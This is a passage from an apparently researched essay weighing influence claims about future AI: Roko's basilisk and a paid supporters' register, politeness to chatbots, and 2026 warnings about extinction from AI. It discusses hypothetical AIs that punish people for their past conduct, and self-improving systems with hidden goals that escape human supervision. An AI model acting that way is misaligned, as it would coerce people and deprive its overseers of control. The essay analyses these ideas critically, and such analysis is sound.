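The Vermont case has moved slowly. In July, Youngblut's lawyer questioned the accuracy of law enforcement's account of the shooting (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). On 28 September, the court held its first hearing in over a year. According to Keays (2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*), the judge was worried about slow progress in sharing evidence and set another hearing for 23 November.

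Prosecutors haven't charged LaSota over any of the deaths (Moise, 2026, *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*). She has pleaded not guilty to a federal gun charge in Maryland and will represent herself (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution*). Andy Ngo of The Post Millennial, a partisan outlet hostile to the group, reported that a judge refused on 24 November to release her before trial.

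None of this shows that Roko's argument caused violence. Showing that would require evidence connecting the argument to a particular act, such as a message in which an attacker gave it as a reason. According to WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder*, when the Pennsylvania prosecutor announced the charge against Zajko, he described evidence of her estrangement from her parents, video from outside their home, matching shell casings and text messages. Neither WHYY report mentions the basilisk.

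Members' unusual beliefs about AI are also a poor explanation on their own, because many peaceful people hold such beliefs. Raemon knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously and mostly get on with their jobs, hobbies and friendships. They aren't a random sample, but they show that taking such ideas seriously needn't lead to violence or even much worry. If evidence emerged that the basilisk had driven someone to kill, it would be a strong reason to present the argument carefully, but it wouldn't be evidence about what a future AI will do.

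### The basilisk as religion

Many people notice that the basilisk resembles a vengeful god. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler examines this resemblance and treats expectations of a superintelligent AI with its own aims as an example of implicit religion, which means religious patterns in activities that people regard as secular. She traces how the argument draws on older religious arguments, and points out the tension in a community that openly rejected religion but returned to its themes.

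Singler's reading helps explain why the idea caught on and why it frightened people who would have dismissed a sermon about hell. It doesn't settle whether the argument is sound. The chemist August Kekulé said the idea of benzene's ring structure came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail, but chemists accepted the structure because it fitted their experiments.

A belief's origin does matter when people offer the belief itself as evidence. If religious habits of thought would make people imagine a punishing AI anyway, the idea's popularity is no evidence that one is coming. We still have to assess Roko's premises separately. Likewise, critics who call all concern about AI a religion may be right about why it appeals to some people, but they still have to answer the evidence that AI systems have done serious things their developers didn't intend.

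## Three claims judged from start to finish

A company offers people a place in a public register of AI supporters, in case a superintelligent AI checks it one day. Some chatbot users say "please" in case later systems remember. In September 2026 two AI researchers warned that AI could kill everyone, which might be a reason to spend effort now on preventing it. All three involve influence claims, so the same steps apply to each, from finding the route to reaching a verdict. Many of the inputs are guesses, which are marked as assumed.

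### A place in a register of AI supporters

The company, RokoProof, made its case in a June 2026 press release, *Beyond the Infohazard* (ACCESS Newswire). RokoProof wrote the release to attract members, so it is promotion rather than reporting. Members earn "Proof Units" by donating, publishing AI safety material that an AI filter scores, or recruiting other people, and recruiters also get a percentage of what their recruits earn. RokoProof says early members secure a far larger share of the record than latecomers will. It says its treasury holds about $353,000 for infrastructure, publicity and alignment research, but it names no research the money has paid for.

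RokoProof's claim depends on a future AI reading the register and treating unlisted people worse than listed ones. It relies on Roko's argument for the AI's motive, so the same doubts about whether the AI would follow through apply.

A small donation wouldn't satisfy Roko's AI, since it demanded all of a donor's disposable income. Someone who pays $50 to be listed has created a permanent record that they knew about the threat and gave less than the AI demanded.

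RokoProof's best argument is that "remaining silent is still a choice". This is true, because decision theory compares all your options, including doing nothing. Not joining any other register is a choice in the same sense. But this only means that silence has an expected value, not that the value is low.

RokoProof adds that silent people will have left no record of which side they were on. That is a reason for an AI to draw no conclusion about them. Suppose 10% of people support safe AI, one in 1,000 of those supporters joins the register, and nobody else does. An AI that finds your name missing should lower its estimate of the chance that you are a supporter from 10% to 9.99%. Finding your name there would be stronger evidence, but weaker than RokoProof implies, since people might also join out of fear, for the Proof Units or as a joke.

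The release isn't evidence that an AI will ever check the register. A company that wants members would publish much the same release either way, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.

The opposed possibilities are unusually easy to find in this case. RokoProof records support for AI *safety*, and many people who support safety want to slow AI down. An AI that wished it had existed sooner might therefore treat the register as a list of people who delayed it. The artist shl0ms sells two crypto tokens in a competing register, *The Basilisk Registry*. One is for friends of the basilisk and the other is for foes, who acknowledge that they risk "infinite torment". The project includes instructions for future basilisks to use it as a primary source. A nervous buyer would have to guess both which register the AI will trust and which side it will favour.

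Here is a calculation that is generous to RokoProof:

| Input | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of joining | $50 | Assumed |
| A superintelligent AI exists in your lifetime | 50% | Assumed |
| It sorts people by whether they supported it | 1 in 100 | Assumed |
| It relies on this register to do so | 1 in 1,000 | Assumed |
| It punishes unlisted people and spares listed ones | 1 in 100 | Assumed |
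| Harm of the punishment | Equal to losing $10 million | Assumed |

Each probability assumes the claims above it are true. Multiplied together, they come to 5 in 100 million, so joining costs $50 and avoids an average of 50 cents of harm. This estimate leaves out AIs that would hold a listing against you. The benefit falls to 25 cents if those are half as likely, and joining does 50 cents of harm if they are twice as likely.

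Even if torment is a million times worse than losing $10 million, these results become either a gain of $250,000 or a loss of $500,000, still depending on the same guess about rivals.

The verdict is to set the claim aside. Waiting also loses little. RokoProof says the record "doesn't care about yesterday's silence", so you could join later if someone found evidence that the record mattered. People who want to fund alignment research have an ordinary reason to do so, and can choose an organisation by looking at its research and accounts.

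### Courtesy to chatbots

People often joke about chatbots by saying they fear a vengeful AI. Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* cites a post from December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, telling people who don't say please that they have clearly never seen a science fiction film. It's harder to find out how many people really have this fear.

The figure people usually quote comes from Future, the publisher that owns TechRadar. In December 2024 Future surveyed 510 people in the United States and 518 in Britain. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports that 12% of respondents are polite to AI because they fear the consequences after a robot uprising. But the detailed results show that this is 12% of AI users, and only about half of the people surveyed used AI:

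| | United States | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use AI | 51% | 45% |
| Polite, among AI users | 67% | 71% |
| Polite in case of an uprising, among polite users | 18% | 17% |
| Polite in case of an uprising, among everyone surveyed | 6% | 5% |

That is about 60 people in total. All the other polite users said they were polite because it is nice or the right thing to do. The two answers add up to 100% in both countries, so respondents probably had to choose between them and couldn't say they were polite out of habit. Tom's Guide's *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants* calls the uprising answer "tongue-in-cheek" and puts the figure at 18% in the previous poll, which TechRadar dates to three months earlier. A sincere fear could fade that quickly, but a joke that people only sometimes feel like making seems a better explanation.

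Other surveys offered different answer options and got different results. Talker Research surveyed 2,000 American volunteers online in June 2024, not a random sample. Among those who were polite to AI, 68% said "it's just my way" and 29% said everyone deserves manners, human or not. If respondents could give only one answer, only 3% gave any other reason, including fear. Yet 39% of the whole sample thought that people's past behaviour towards AI would one day be taken into account somehow. Many people evidently expect past behaviour towards AI to count but aren't polite for that reason.

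Most reasons for courtesy have nothing to do with a future AI. In a March 2026 survey of 2,000 American office workers, also by Talker Research, one respondent worried that being rude to a robot might carry over to people. Another thought that "please" gets better answers, which anyone can test by sending the same requests with and without it. Concern for the system itself depends on whether present chatbots have interests that rudeness could harm. That is a serious question, but such interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI to retaliate. Only one of the quoted reasons, to be "remembered positively when our robot overlords take over", is an influence claim.

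This claim depends on a later AI treating people according to how they behaved earlier, which is less strange than the basilisk's mechanism. Companies can store conversations and connect them to accounts. A later service might have a practical reason to treat abusive customers worse, because they may be abusive again. This would be a precaution rather than a punishment, so it doesn't raise the problem of follow-through. But it would apply to abuse, not to leaving out "please". In the 2024 Talker survey, 25% of people described themselves as not polite but to the point, and only 7% said they sometimes swore or were abrupt.

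There are rival possibilities here too. A company might use old chats to find agreeable customers who will accept a higher price, or an AI might prefer short messages. These don't cancel the original claim exactly, because most human institutions treat polite people a little better and chatbots learn from human writing. Courtesy is probably slightly favoured on balance, but nobody has measured it.

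To put numbers on the fear, it helps to separate an ordinary company from an AI that has taken over:

| Input (all assumed) | Later service | AI takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It happens | 5% | 10% |
| If so, it treats curt people worse than polite ones | 2% | 1 in a million |
| Harm to a curt person | $1,000 | $10 million |
| Average harm that courtesy avoids | $1 | $1 |

But courtesy also takes time to type. At one extra second per message, ten messages a day add up to about an hour a year, worth perhaps $15. On these guesses, fear alone doesn't justify a year of courtesy, though someone whose guesses were ten times higher would conclude the opposite. For many people, courtesy takes almost no extra effort or even saves some, because they would have to make an effort to leave the "please" out.

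People's courtesy also costs OpenAI money, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as "tens of millions of dollars well spent — you never know", as quoted in RNZ's *Do we need to be saying 'please' and 'thanks' to AI?*. One expert RNZ interviewed thinks the environmental worry is overblown, since most of the energy goes on producing complex answers.

The claim is worth watching, and one sign to look for is a company using the tone of customers' old chats to decide how to treat them. Researchers could also test this by giving a model pairs of customer histories that differ only in tone and asking it to allocate refunds. For now, habit, better answers and concern for the system are all better reasons to be polite than fear.

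### Preventing extinction

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed with him and puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

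Both researchers worry about recursive self-improvement, in which companies hand over AI development to AIs, progress becomes too fast for people to supervise, and the resulting systems don't share human values. Neither was talking mainly about today's chatbots. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hubinger thinks the risk from current models is low.

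The route is an ordinary forecast, as it was for the student choosing a course. People expect a danger and act now to reduce it. If someone finds a better way to test a model for hidden goals, developers can use it before they release the model. The test works whether or not any AI ever learns who invented it.

The break-in at Hugging Face supports only an early part of the argument, and the warnings themselves are weaker evidence. Critics call the warnings marketing, but Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that they could lead to pauses and hurt the companies' plans to sell shares. Hubinger's admission that his employer has no plan would also be poor marketing. These are good reasons to think the researchers are sincere, but people who already fear extinction are more likely to go into alignment research, so their sincerity is little evidence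 that the estimate is right.

Other estimates are far lower. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a study in which 89 superforecasters and other experts gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by the end of the century. Spread evenly, that is about 0.05% per decade, so Hubinger's figure is at least 200 times higher. Superforecasters have since badly underestimated AI's progress, which is a reason to raise their estimate, though nobody can say by how much.

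The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety although he hadn't made up his mind about the risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) argues that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. This has to mean 0.1 percentage points, such as from 5% to 4.9%, because cutting a 5% risk by a thousandth of its value would save only about 400,000 lives on average.

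A smaller reduction could still be worthwhile. Suppose a research programme costs $100 million, and that a health charity could save a life for every $5,000, or 20,000 lives with the same money. Both figures are assumed. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the programme saves more lives if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 20,000/8.2 billion, or about 2.4 in a million. How much of the danger it has to remove depends on how large the danger is:

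| Chance of extinction this decade | Basis | Share of the danger the programme must remove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | The 0.38% forecast, spread evenly | 1 in 200 |
| 1% | Assumed | 1 in 4,100 |
| 10% | Hubinger's minimum | 1 in 41,000 |

The calculation counts only people who are alive now, so it doesn't depend on trillions of future lives.

The programme could also make things worse, for instance by making AI more useful and so speeding up the race. Suppose it has a 60% chance of removing one part in 1,000 of the danger and a 40% chance of adding the same amount. On average, it then removes one part in 5,000, which is easily enough at Hubinger's 10%, just short at 1%, and far too little at 0.05%.

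### The comparison with Roko's basilisk

On 9 September, Albert Burneko wrote in Defector that the warnings had made him think of the basilisk. Burneko complains that people inside the industry want everyone to accept AI as inevitable, so that the public argues about how to build it rather than whether to. In Burneko's view, the basilisk has the same effect because it "makes the future into the past" and leaves no room for people to decide together not to allow a technology that could kill them. Burneko also mocks the numbers by giving a 2% chance that blogs will bring the planets into alignment.

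The charge of fatalism fits some of the industry. OpenAI's chief scientist has described the dangers of losing control but says the company is pursuing self-improving AI because that is the only way to stay at the frontier. The charge doesn't fit Coxon, whom Burneko treats as a possible exception. In the thread that Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes, Coxon attacks the excuse that competitors will go ahead anyway, and suggests that stopping the race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Three days after the column appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. People who thought the future was fixed would have no reason to ask for a ban or a slowdown.

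The two claims differ at three steps of the assessment:

| | Roko's basilisk | Extinction warnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Route | The AI responds to what you did, so it has to know about you | Your work changes what people build, and the AI need not know you exist |
| Opposed possibilities | An AI that punishes helpers, with no evidence about which kind is likelier | Safety work that backfires, which people can study one measure at a time |
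| Size of the probability | Roko said one in 500, with no observation behind it | Forecasts from 0.38% by 2100 to more than 10% in a decade |

The last row separates the three claims less than people might expect. Roko's one in 500 is 0.2%, about half of the low forecast for extinction, so the basilisk can't be dismissed just because his number is small. Its weak point is its mechanism. The planets joke has the same weakness, since nobody has suggested how a blog could move a planet. By contrast, researchers can describe how a badly trained AI might cause a disaster and test parts of that account.

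### What a sceptic can still say

A sceptic can accept all this and still refuse to use the numbers. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that no data, model or forecasting record supports Hubinger's 10%, and that the public will mistake it for an expert measurement. Gold thinks people can reasonably warn others and explain how things could go wrong, but without a made-up probability. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, and has written that the wide spread of forecasts shows how little anyone knows.

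They are right about the quality of the numbers. But using the table above takes only a rough judgement about whether the danger is nearer 0.05% or 10%, and people who refuse to make one still have to decide how much to spend. Gold's advice is better suited to issuing public warnings than to setting budgets.

Another objection concerns how a powerful AI would kill every human. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports that Michael Vermeer of RAND calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because each relies on untestable assumptions about the steps involved. Vermeer and colleagues studied nuclear weapons, engineered germs and deliberate changes to the climate. They found that extinction "cannot be ruled out", but anyone attempting it would have to overcome major constraints. If they are right, the probability of extinction should be much lower,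 although a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would still be worth preventing. They also identify useful precautions that don't depend on predicting what an AI will want, such as guarding nuclear weapons and dangerous germs.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* notes that governments don't worry much about extinction through alien invasion either. That is a fair reply to arguments from mere possibility. It has less force against the September warnings, because companies are openly trying to build the systems in question, while no alien invasion is known to be in preparation.

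The sceptic's strongest objection concerns how much the precaution would help. Nobody has measured how much of the danger a safety programme removes, and Gowers's figure of 0.1 points is an illustration. The effect of Coxon's temporary ban is even less certain, and the ban would cost far more than research and could put less careful developers in the lead. The Center for AI Safety replies that an American slowdown would probably slow Chinese companies too, because they often copy American models instead of advancing the frontier themselves. This is plausible, but the Center campaigns on AI risk, and its argument about how competitors would respond is not evidence that they would respond that way.

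Whether to act now therefore depends on the measure proposed. Safety research, incident reporting and better controls on how companies test their agents are affordable and reversible, and they produce evidence, so it makes sense to start them now and set a date to review them. The case for a ban deserves investigation, especially into whether other countries would join and how anyone would check that they complied. It still makes sense to save for the pension that The Irish Times wondered about, because even a 10% chance of extinction leaves a 90% chance that you will need one.

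### The verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | Finding that would most change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Join a register in case a superintelligence checks it | Set aside | A developer's enforceable plan to have its AI treat people according to the register |
| Be polite in case later AIs remember | Keep watching | A company using the tone of old chats to decide how it treats customers |
| Work now to prevent extinction from AI | Act on cheap, reversible measures and investigate a ban | Good evidence that the measures don't reduce the danger, or that a ban would |
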